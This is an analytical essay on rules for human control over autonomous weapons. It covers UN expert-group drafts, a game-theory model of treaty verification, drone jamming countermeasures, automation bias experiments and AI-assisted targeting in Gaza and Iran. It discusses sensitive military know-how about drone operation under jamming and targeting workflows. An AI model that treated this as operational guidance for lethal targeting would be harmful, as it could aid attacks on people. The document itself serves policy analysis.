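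The evidence on either side is thin. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that new technologies often increase the risks to civilians. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) compares Russia's claim with its conduct in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than the year before. Gerald Mako, who wrote the analysis, concludes that Russia's AI-assisted drones have worsened compliance with IHL.

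But he says a person still made the final decision to attack. He describes Russian pilots who hunted civilians with cable-guided drones that they fully controlled until impact. These cases are good evidence that human control does not stop a soldier who wants to kill civilians, but poor evidence about autonomous weapons, since software did not choose the victims.

A human-control rule would allow software that helps the operator. A drone could warn its pilot that the vehicle ahead looks like an ambulance and leave the decision to the pilot. An army could gain much of the promised accuracy this way if people do more than approve whatever the software proposes, which reports from Gaza give reason to doubt. This approach also requires a communications link between the pilot and the drone.

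Jamming attacks that link. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video, and near the target, where the defender has often placed it, the noise drowns out the signal. The picture breaks up and the pilot loses the drone. An army can respond in several ways:

- It can connect the pilot to the drone with a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds in flight and which radio noise cannot affect. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag.
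- It can let the pilot lock the drone onto a target before the signal fails, so that software completes the approach, much as a Javelin steers itself after launch.
- It can let the software search for a target and attack without the pilot.

Only the last of these gives up human control over the choice of target, so an army can keep the rule despite jamming, but the rule becomes more of a handicap. A drone on a cable cannot reach as far as some radio drones can, and a pilot cannot lock onto a tank that is still behind a hill when the signal fails. Each piloted drone also needs its pilot's attention, while one soldier might launch fifty that search for targets themselves. An army that is short of pilots and heavily jammed has the most to gain from dropping the rule, and would gain even more if its enemy still followed it.

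### Two reasons to keep the same rule

People support human control for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The humanitarian case is that the rule is right even if the enemy ignores it. The arms-control case is that each side should hold back because the other does. The difference matters mainly when one side cheats, because only the humanitarian case still gives the other side a reason to comply.

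The humanitarian case for human control can succeed even when the arms-control case fails. Suppose two countries at war have both promised to keep a person in control of every attack, but the northern army breaks its promise and releases drones that search for their own targets. The southern army keeps its pilots, who call off strikes when a school bus turns into the road. In a year, they spare 200 northern civilians who would have died if the south had also used searching drones. That benefit doesn't depend on what the north does. The arms-control case fails because the south has received no restraint in return. Its own people face the northern drones, and it may be losing ground.

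International humanitarian law already requires an army to spare civilians even when its enemy does not. The arguments from legal judgement, blame and morality likewise support human control whether or not the enemy keeps to it. Jamming does not refute these arguments, though it shows that keeping the rule puts an army at a military disadvantage.

The argument about escalation is harder to classify as for or against human control. A navy that keeps a sailor in charge of each shot could interrupt the exchange in the strait on its own, but it might lose several boats while the sailor was deciding. Few navies would accept that risk for long unless the other navy also kept a sailor in charge.

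Two armies could comply with an arms-control agreement by keeping a pilot for every drone, and those pilots could still hunt civilians.

A government that complies only if its rival does needs to know whether the rival is cheating, but one that accepts the humanitarian case for human control can keep the rule without knowing this.

### How likely must detection be?

A simple repeated game can show how much such a government needs to know. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

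Two rivals choose each year whether to keep human control or abandon it.

| What happens in a year | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both keep control | 3 to each |
| One abandons control alone | 5 to that side |
| Both abandon control | 1 to each |

The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff next year is worth 90% as much as the same payoff now. If one side breaches the rule, the other detects it with probability q each year. After detection, both sides abandon control permanently.

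Mutual restraint is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Mutual abandonment is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Call the value of cheating V. The cheat receives 5 this year. By next year the other side has either detected the breach, which leaves the cheat with 10, or missed it, which leaves the cheat where it started, with V:

V = 5 + 0.9 × [10q + (1 − q)V]

Solving for V gives:

V = (5 + 9q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

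Restraint holds if 30 is at least as large as V. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives:

3 + 27q ≥ 5 + 9q

So 18q must be at least 2, which means q must be at least 1/9, or about 11%. This looks encouraging, because at that rate cheating would go undetected for nearly a decade on average, yet the prospect of losing the agreement would still be just enough to deter it.

If heavy jamming raises the payoff for abandoning control alone from 5 to 10, the condition becomes 3 + 27q ≥ 10 + 9q, so q must be at least 7/18, or about 39%. Each extra point in that payoff raises the threshold by 1/18. If the payoff exceeded 21, even certain detection would not deter a state from abandoning control.

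The result also depends heavily on how much governments value future payoffs. A government that is losing a war and thinks it has an even chance of surviving the year has little reason to care about later years. If d is the discount factor and T is the payoff for abandoning control alone, the threshold is (T − 3)(1 − d) / (2d).

| Discount factor | Detection needed if abandoning alone pays 5 | Detection needed if it pays 10 |
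|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 43% | No rate is enough |
| 0.5 | 100% | No rate is enough |

These thresholds assume that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual abandonment. The arguments about accuracy and jamming could most weaken the case for human control as arms control by challenging that assumption. If autonomous weapons spared civilians, or if jamming made piloted drones almost useless to both armies, the payoff from mutual abandonment might exceed 3. Neither side would then want the agreement, and inspectors could not keep it in force.

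The model also leaves out false alarms. Suppose that in any year when both sides comply, a false alarm has a 5% chance of ending the agreement. Restraint is then worth about 24 instead of 30, and the detection rate needed in the original game rises from 11% to 21%. Evidence about software may well be ambiguous enough to cause such alarms, which is one reason the achievable detection rate matters as much as the required rate.

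Several other simplifications make restraint look easier than it would be. The game repeats every year, but a real breach might win the war in a month, before the victim could respond. The victim's losses before it responds do not affect the threshold, although they would affect whether a government signed at all. The game also has only two players. A third country might use searching drones against one of them, giving it a reason to abandon human control unrelated to the other's conduct.

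The payoffs also leave out conscience, which may make the model too pessimistic. Suppose a government accepts the humanitarian case and counts its own abandonment of control as a loss of 2 a year. Cheating alone is then worth 3 to it instead of 5, no more than restraint, and the detection rate needed to deter it falls to zero. If jamming raises the payoff for cheating to 10, the same government gets 8 after subtracting that loss, so it would again be tempted to cheat.

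## Writing a human-control rule that states can follow

Governments cannot detect breaches of a rule until they agree on what counts as a breach. Drafters have to decide what human control consists of, when a person must exercise it, and how to word the requirement, and each choice changes which attacks the rule allows.

### What control consists of

Article 36 originally asked for adequate information, a positive human action and accountability. By 2016 it also asked that the technology be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that a person be able to intervene in time. These additions close a gap in the first list, because an officer who has excellent intelligence and presses the button herself still has little control if the weapon behaves in ways its engineers did not expect.

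Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armies already accept. Soldiers have long fired at targets they could not see, so a definition of meaningful human control that most existing weapons would fail cannot explain what is new about autonomous ones. On their account, the operator must make an informed, conscious decision and know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. They hold that control also depends on work done before battle, because the armed forces must have tested the weapon and trained the operator well enough for her decision to govern what the weapon does.

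Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, asked what an army would do in practice to keep control. They sorted the possible measures into three groups:

- Limits on the weapon: which types of target it may attack, for how long and over what area, and whether it shuts itself down afterwards.
- Limits on the environment: using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out with warnings, barriers and exclusion zones.
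- Human-machine interaction: letting a person supervise the weapon and step in to stop it.

A military can partly make up for a weakness in one group with strength in another. For example, a gun on a ship at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of such control with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

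Suppose a heat-seeking shell hits a school bus. The shell fails the tracking condition because its sensor responds to a warm engine whether or not children are on board. It also fails the tracing condition if everyone involved assumed someone else had checked for buses.

Neither condition requires anyone to be watching. A drone could satisfy both while its commander was asleep if it broke off its attack whenever she would have wanted it to. Campaigners who want a human decision in every attack would reject that result, which shows that they value the decision itself as well as the outcome.

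The SIPRI and ICRC list is the most useful of these accounts for arms control because officers can put its limits in an order. If one officer writes "tanks only, this valley, thirty minutes", another will know what the order permits. The limits are meant to make the weapon respond to the officer's moral reasons, but she cannot order it to do so.

### When a person has to exercise control

A rule can require a human decision at every engagement or let people exercise control beforehand by limiting the mission. In the last week of the Geneva talks, the chair suggested a compromise that would let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with IHL. The transcript of the debate, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records objections from both sides.

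Pakistan's delegate worried that the word "provided" would let an officer satisfy the rule by determining in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if she had no means of restraining it after launch. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. An officer who studies the maps for an hour and then launches a weapon she cannot recall has shown care but has no capacity to change what happens next.

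Israel had the opposite complaint. Its delegate said that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and that people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and activation.

Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Norway read the Irish wording more narrowly, to mean that when the law requires a judgement, a person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. Norway also wanted the text to cover reassessment when circumstances change.

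Norway's reading seems the best of these. It would cover a drone that circles a town for hours while the streets fill with people, without requiring a sailor to approve every shot at an incoming missile.

The existing duty to verify targets supports this distinction. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides that duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object the weapon will attack (individuation).

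Suppose an officer sends a drone to find enemy self-propelled guns in a valley. Before launch, she can study the valley, check how often the sensor mistakes a crane for a gun, and conclude that such guns are military objectives, but she cannot know which vehicle the drone will pick or whether its crew will have climbed out to surrender by then.

Sari concludes that an operator cannot fully meet the duty when she activates such a weapon, because the duty concerns the actual object selected. By his account, the ICRC suggests that she must meet it in full before launch. If both are right, she may launch the weapon only if she already knows which object it will select. Few armies would accept that, so governments have to decide how much of the final step after launch a machine may perform.

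Limits on a mission reduce this problem but do not remove it. They work best when nearly everything that matches the target profile is a lawful target, as with missiles flying towards a warship. They work badly for lorries, because both armies and civilians drive them.

### "Meaningful", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate"

The word "meaningful" sets a minimum. A person with no real role, such as one who presses a button whenever a light comes on, does not meet it in any setting. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is a variable standard. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. That is sensible, but it leaves open whether the appropriate level might sometimes be almost none. The directive that contains the phrase may also change.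 IANS reports that President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, which the Pentagon had not released by late September.

The phrases also differ on whether people need judgement, control or both. *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (Oh, 2026) describes a useful distinction that Pakistan drew between the two in 2025. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions. Control is the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target or method. On this view, a commander who decides wisely but cannot stop the weapon has exercised judgement without control.

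The expert group's draft of December 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group later settled on "control and human judgment", and delegates spent a lot of their last week on the change in order. "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the original phrase but only "judgment" in the new one, so a government could argue that software may supply the control. Pakistan objected that only people set the area, the duration and the target profile.

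Britain preferred the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs and that it is essential that a person make the legal judgements. Israel supported the change because "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggested continuous supervision. Greece accepted it on the understanding that other parts of the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

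The ICRC offered a way to avoid much of this dispute. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This is more precise than any of the three phrases because it specifies what a commander has to control. How tightly she has to control it still depends on the practical measures attached to the phrase.

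### The December 2025 draft

The December draft followed what negotiators call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC's delegate said the idea was to first rule out the systems that are hardest to control, then restrict the others.

The first tier of the draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that were inherently indiscriminate, caused unnecessary suffering or could not be used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, or when nobody could anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires. States were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons they could not use lawfully, except small numbers kept for training and developing countermeasures.

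The second tier listed measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements.
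- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, to reduce harm to civilians.

Many of these ideas were already familiar from the expert group's 2023 report, which had called for limits on targets, duration and scope. But "should" is weaker than "must", and delegates disagreed about how binding the list was. Canada did not consider the measures cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted states to apply them only "where appropriate". Bangladesh warned that such language would turn essential safeguards into options. Pakistan suggested that if the group could not make the measures mandatory, it should at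 least not make them optional.

The ICRC pointed out that the measures were already quite lenient. They set no maximum area or time, and some required only that a user be able to do something, not that the user actually do it.

### What a limit on area and time achieves

The missing figures can make a large difference. An army could program the same drone to search for armoured vehicles over 4 square kilometres for half an hour, or over 100 square kilometres for 24 hours. Area multiplied by time is a rough measure of how many chances the drone has to meet something it should not attack, and it is 1,200 times higher for the second mission.

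| Mission | Area | Duration | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 square km | 0.5 hours | 2 square km hours |
| Long | 100 square km | 24 hours | 2,400 square km hours |

The long mission has 1,200 times the exposure of the short one. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilian vehicle the sensor would mistake for a target appears on average once in every 100 square kilometre hours. The expected number of such vehicles is then 2 / 100 = 0.02 on the short mission and 2,400 / 100 = 24 on the long one. If the vehicles appear independently at a steady rate, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%, on the short mission, and meeting one is practically certain on the long mission.

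Both missions are nevertheless limited in area and duration. A government could say in good faith that 100 square kilometres for a day is a limit, and the December draft contained no figure that rival governments could cite in reply.

A cap on the number of engagements helps when the other limits are loose. If the drone carried many small missiles but had to stop after two strikes and wait for a person to authorise more, it could destroy at most two civilian vehicles during the long mission before somebody looked at the results. Norway's delegate supported such a cap for this reason, calling fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent.

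States could also agree on a ceiling in square kilometre hours, but they would still need separate limits on area and time. A ceiling of 2 would permit a 72-second search of 100 square kilometres, far too large an area for most commanders to check beforehand. Half an hour above a crowded market may be much more dangerous than a day above an empty sea, so a workable rule would probably need different ceilings for towns, open country and the ocean. Even generous ceilings would let two governments agree on whether a particular order had exceeded them.

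### What the September 2026 report kept and lost

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text, dated 5 June 2026, and two draft reports that it circulated on 7 July and 3 September. These later drafts added some safeguards to the December version, but negotiators removed most of the additions, along with several older provisions, in the final negotiations.

According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the November review conference formally endorsed the elements in the adopted report. Under these elements, states should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control, set appropriate limits on the scale, target types, duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop or neutralise the weapon where feasible. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Oh and IANS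 describe what was dropped.

| Provision | In the drafts | In the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to stop the weapon | Yes | Yes, where feasible |
| Measures against data bias and automation bias | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility remains with people | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Yes | No |
| Human approval for changes to mission parameters | Yes | No |
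| Ban on use when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Added in 2026 | No |
| Human review of targets identified by AI | Yes | No |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | No |

Automation bias, which the report still addresses, is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

The group also dropped a clause on states reviewing modified weapons and the clause against manufacturing or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Human Rights Watch says the text now covers only IHL, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. The chair's summary, in the transcript of the United Nations preparatory meeting, uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat wider than IHL because some human rights law continues to apply in war.

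Losing the four technical terms matters because commanders rely on those qualities when they set limits. Oh reports definitions that a University of Nottingham representative offered during the talks. Predictability means being able to expect reliably how a weapon will behave in foreseeable conditions. Explainability means being able to understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour in those conditions. Traceability means recording and preserving that information so that people can reconstruct what happened. Reliability, in its ordinary sense, means that the weapon performs consistently.

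Russia, India and Israel found some of these terms unclear, and Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for a system that learns. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. According to another United Nations transcript, Australia had already suggested a reasonable solution, which was to require that the weapon be "adequately" predictable and explainable, meaning enough to inform human judgement. Britain thought that traceability overlapped with explainability and proposed keeping only explainability. A few more words could have settled these drafting disagreements, so they do not explain why the group removed all four terms.

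Stop Killer Robots considers an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects a key part of meaningful human control, and says this understanding depends on all four qualities. Some of this idea remains in the adopted report. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the measures are based on a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

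That requirement is weaker than the deleted ban. An army can study a weapon thoroughly, learn that it cannot foresee the weapon's effects in a crowded city, and use it there anyway. The ban would have prohibited that use directly. Israel had objected that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess expected harm, not foreknowledge of a weapon's effects. The United States thought the ban duplicated the general duty to comply with IHL. An army that used a weapon it could not aim or limit would probably violate that duty, but the ban would have made the violation much easier to identify.

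The most important loss for a rule about human control is human review of AI-identified targets before an attack. Without it, the report still calls for human judgement but does not require anyone to look at the target.

### A definition based on capability

Paragraph 25 of the report defines the weapons by their capability, but it excludes a system from the definition when the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the time.

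The exclusion extends to a "specific group of targets", a phrase close to the one in the American directive. The chair explained in the United Nations transcript that the attackers must have determined the group themselves. If they name only a class of targets and leave the system to find its members, the exclusion does not apply.

This distinction is clear enough for an officer to use, but it means that the same drone can fall under the rule on one flight and outside it on the next. A drone with both manual and autonomous modes always has the capability, but the exclusion seems to apply when a pilot chooses the target and the moment of attack. An outsider therefore needs to know what the operator did, as well as what she was flying, to tell whether the rule covered a particular strike.

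The definition is less clear about which components count as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted version covers weapons and technological components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the new wording may cover looser networks, although the chair said the meaning had not changed. In such a network, a surveillance drone might find a vehicle, a computer miles away might classify it, and a missile launcher might fire, with different machines doing each job on another day. The older wording covered a component only if it had a meaningful link to the weapon, but a literal reading of the new wording might include a sensor merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

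A wide reading of "weapon" prevents a government from avoiding the rule by putting the targeting software on a separate device. It might also require governments to legally review radars and computers that nobody has previously regarded as weapons. States could easily disagree in good faith about whether such equipment needs review.

### Türkiye's reading

Türkiye's position that the text adds nothing to existing law covered more than the terms for control. A few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that her government understood any paragraph using the word "must" in the draft at that stage to reflect duties states already had, and to apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations.

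This matters because states do not all have the same obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks and requires its members to review new weapons. Türkiye's view is that a sentence saying states must conduct legal reviews may require more of the protocol's parties than of Türkiye. Ukraine's delegate had argued earlier in the week that weapons reviews are an emerging standard of international law, even for states that have not joined the protocol.

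Türkiye also said that the references to control do not require constant direct human control at every phase, but few supporters of the rule now demand that. Türkiye's other qualifications matter more, because if every "must" applies only as far as existing law already requires, the text cannot settle a dispute between two governments that disagree about existing law. It can still give them a common vocabulary and a list of sensible precautions, which is roughly what Türkiye wanted when it described the text as a technical reference.

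### The Red Cross proposal

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would set a clearer limit. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed prohibiting the development and use of systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and of any others whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

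The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing. A sensor would have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and an active soldier from one who is wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC adds that police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might obtain them too.

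The ban's main advantage for arms control is that nobody would have to judge whether the level of human control was appropriate in a given context. A sentry gun that fires automatically at anyone crossing a fence would be illegal whatever its range, its hours of operation or the training of its crew.

The ban would still leave some hard cases. A weapon that recognises tanks will kill the people inside them, but its target profile represents a vehicle, so the ban would allow it. If a weapon detects rifles or mobile phones, its profile should count as representing people, because people carry both. Motorcycles would be more contentious, since the rider makes up much of what the sensor detects.

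The ban is easier to understand than to verify. A drone may need to recognise people in order to avoid them, so finding a person-detector in its code would not prove a breach. A breach depends on whether detecting a person triggers an attack or prevents one, and a small change to the program could reverse that. Armies would also give up a good deal under the ban, because they use small drones to attack soldiers on foot as well as vehicles.

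The ICRC's second proposal would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. These are much less likely than a bus to become civilian objects between launch and impact. The December draft referred to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as an earlier version of this restriction. The adopted report contains neither of the ICRC's clauses, so its prohibitions largely restate IHL.

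### Four weapons under the candidate rules

Applying the rules to four systems shows where the rules differ. The first is a ship-defence gun, such as the Phalanx, operating in automatic mode against incoming missiles. The second is a drone that homes in on a tank after its operator has selected that tank and ordered the attack. The third is a munition that searches an area for armoured vehicles and chooses which to strike. The fourth is software that proposes a list of targets, which an officer approves before crewed aircraft attack.

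| System | A person approves each target | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | September report with the ICRC's clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun | Forbidden in automatic mode | Allowed with limits | Allowed with limits | Allowed against missiles |
| Homing drone | Allowed | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Area-search munition | Forbidden | Allowed if people can anticipate and limit its effects | Allowed with looser limits | Allowed against tanks, forbidden against people |
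| Approved target list | Allowed | Probably outside the definition | Probably outside the definition | Probably outside the definition |

The American standard could permit all four, since each government decides which level of judgement is appropriate.

Requiring approval for each target is the clearest rule, but it would wrongly prohibit the ship's gun. The crew would have to switch off a defence that endangers few civilians just when they most needed it. A drafter could exempt the defence of crewed ships against incoming weapons, much as the American directive exempts some supervised defensive systems from its special senior review. Such an exemption is easy to describe as long as it covers only objects flying at the ship.

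Mission limits work well for the gun. Its crew can restrict it to one part of the sky and to objects with the speed and course of a missile, activate it when they expect an attack, and switch it off afterwards. The September definition applies to weapons capable of causing loss of life, so it covers a gun that can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, even if the crew uses it only against missiles, which carry nobody.

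The homing drone is an easy case as long as it follows the tank its operator chose. If the tank drives into a wood and the software then locks on to a different vehicle, the machine has selected a target. The deleted clause on mission parameters would have given critics a good argument that this change needed fresh human approval. A better rule would explicitly require a drone that loses its chosen target to break off or return the decision to a person.

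The texts differ most on the area-search munition. The December draft would probably have allowed the short mission of 2 square kilometre hours, if the commander knew the area and the sensor was dependable. Critics would have had solid grounds under that draft to object to the long mission of 2,400 square kilometre hours, because she could hardly anticipate what the munition would meet over a whole day. Under the September report, she should still limit the area and the time, but the report lacks the specific ban and the cap on engagements, so her government could defend the long mission more easily. The ICRC's clauses would rule out people and ordinary lorries as targets for either mission, but would not set a maximum area or duration for a search for tanks.

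The approved target list exposes the largest gap. An officer chooses the target and time of each attack, so the strikes seem to fall within the exclusion in paragraph 25, even if the software proposed every name or building on the list. The ICRC's ban would not apply either, since it concerns autonomous weapons. A loose reading of "operating together" might bring the software within the definition if it fed targets to an autonomous weapon, but not if a human pilot dropped the bombs. The officer would satisfy a rule that requires only a person's approval whether she spent an hour or a few seconds on each target.

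## Whether people who approve machine-chosen targets are in control

Militaries use the term "decision-support system" for software that proposes targets for a person to approve. If officers approve every proposal without examining it, their government can obey the letter of a human-control rule even though the officers decide almost nothing. Evidence on whether this happens comes from experiments on people who take advice from machines, and from accounts of the wars in Iraq, Gaza and Iran.

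### Experiments on machine advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's advice despite good reasons to follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment that looked for both in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether its advice was right or wrong. Everyone completed ten rounds, after five practice rounds that showed them how well they were doing.

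Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it contradicted their first answer about half the time. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most willing to follow an AI's advice. Their estimated rate of switching to follow it was 25%, compared with 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% among those with the most.

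These percentages do not measure automation bias directly, because they count switches to the right answer together with switches to the wrong one. The participants also identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. People with so little skill at the task may reasonably follow a well-tested machine, but trained analysts have less justification for doing so.

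In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

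The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. If 702 civilians each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 45% of them, they received it in about 1,580 rounds, close to the 1,592 the paper analyses. The paper therefore seems to count people as rejecting advice when they kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

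*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments from 2024 in which participants in a simulation identified enemies and civilian allies, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. The advice lowered their accuracy by about 20% in both experiments. Participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so it was easier for the robot to persuade them to call off an attack than to make one.

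Experts may do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the others paid online workers to make decisions in which they had no stake.

Targeting staff are experts with a great deal at stake, but they work in worse conditions than laboratory subjects do. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the ICRC, says in Gault (2026), *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that people trust machines more when tired, stressed and in a hurry. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors from trusting a machine too much when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better targeting software may therefore make officers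 worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

### Iraq, Gaza and Iran

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to faults in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its system for telling friend from foe. Units also had an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. This is the best documented of the three cases, and Britain's defence ministry published a summary of its accident investigation in 2004. It is not a pure example of automation bias, because both the people and the machines failed.

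The evidence from Gaza is more disputed. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published anonymous Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently. The admission of poor vetting came from the magazine's unnamed sources, although Gault attributes it to the army itself.

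Kahn and colleagues consider the reports that decisions took seconds "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders controlled the policy, but this does not show how much control anyone had over a particular attack. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, still summarises media investigations as finding that Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate targets recommended by AI. The general claim that targets were poorly checked therefore has more support than the claim that decisions took 20 seconds.

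In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system works. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in live satellite or drone video. A user checks the label, selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles, and can order the strike from the same screen.

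Accounts of the first day differ on what Maven and other AI tools helped people do. IANS, relaying the Washington Post, reports that an Anthropic chatbot helped the military "identify" nearly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Post as writing that AI helped the military "strike" 1,000. The difference matters because planners can identify a target and then reject it.

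Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance.

### A thousand targets in a day

One person who reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 1.44 minutes for each. Spending 30 minutes on each target would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

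| Who reviews the 1,000 targets | Time or staff needed |
|---|---|
| One person, working for 24 hours | 1.44 minutes per target |
| One commander, on an eight-hour shift | 29 seconds per target |
| A cell of 20 sharing the list, on eight-hour shifts | 9.6 minutes per target |
| One reviewer per target, for 30 minutes | 63 people |
| Three reviewers per target, for 30 minutes each | 188 people |

A cell of 20 is realistic. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with Maven and about 20 people matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people supporting it. But nobody has published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets.

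By this calculation, no single commander could have examined every target closely that day, but a careful review was feasible, since 63 reviewers, or even 188, are few for an armed force that once used 2,000 people for the job. If the review was hasty, the Pentagon could have prevented that with more staff or a slower campaign.

The review may not have been hasty, because the work probably began long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the United States compiled its list of fixed Iranian targets over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised it. Reviewers would then have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. In two days, 32 people could have given each target half an hour. The number of targets also depends on whether a base with ten buildings counts as one target or ten.

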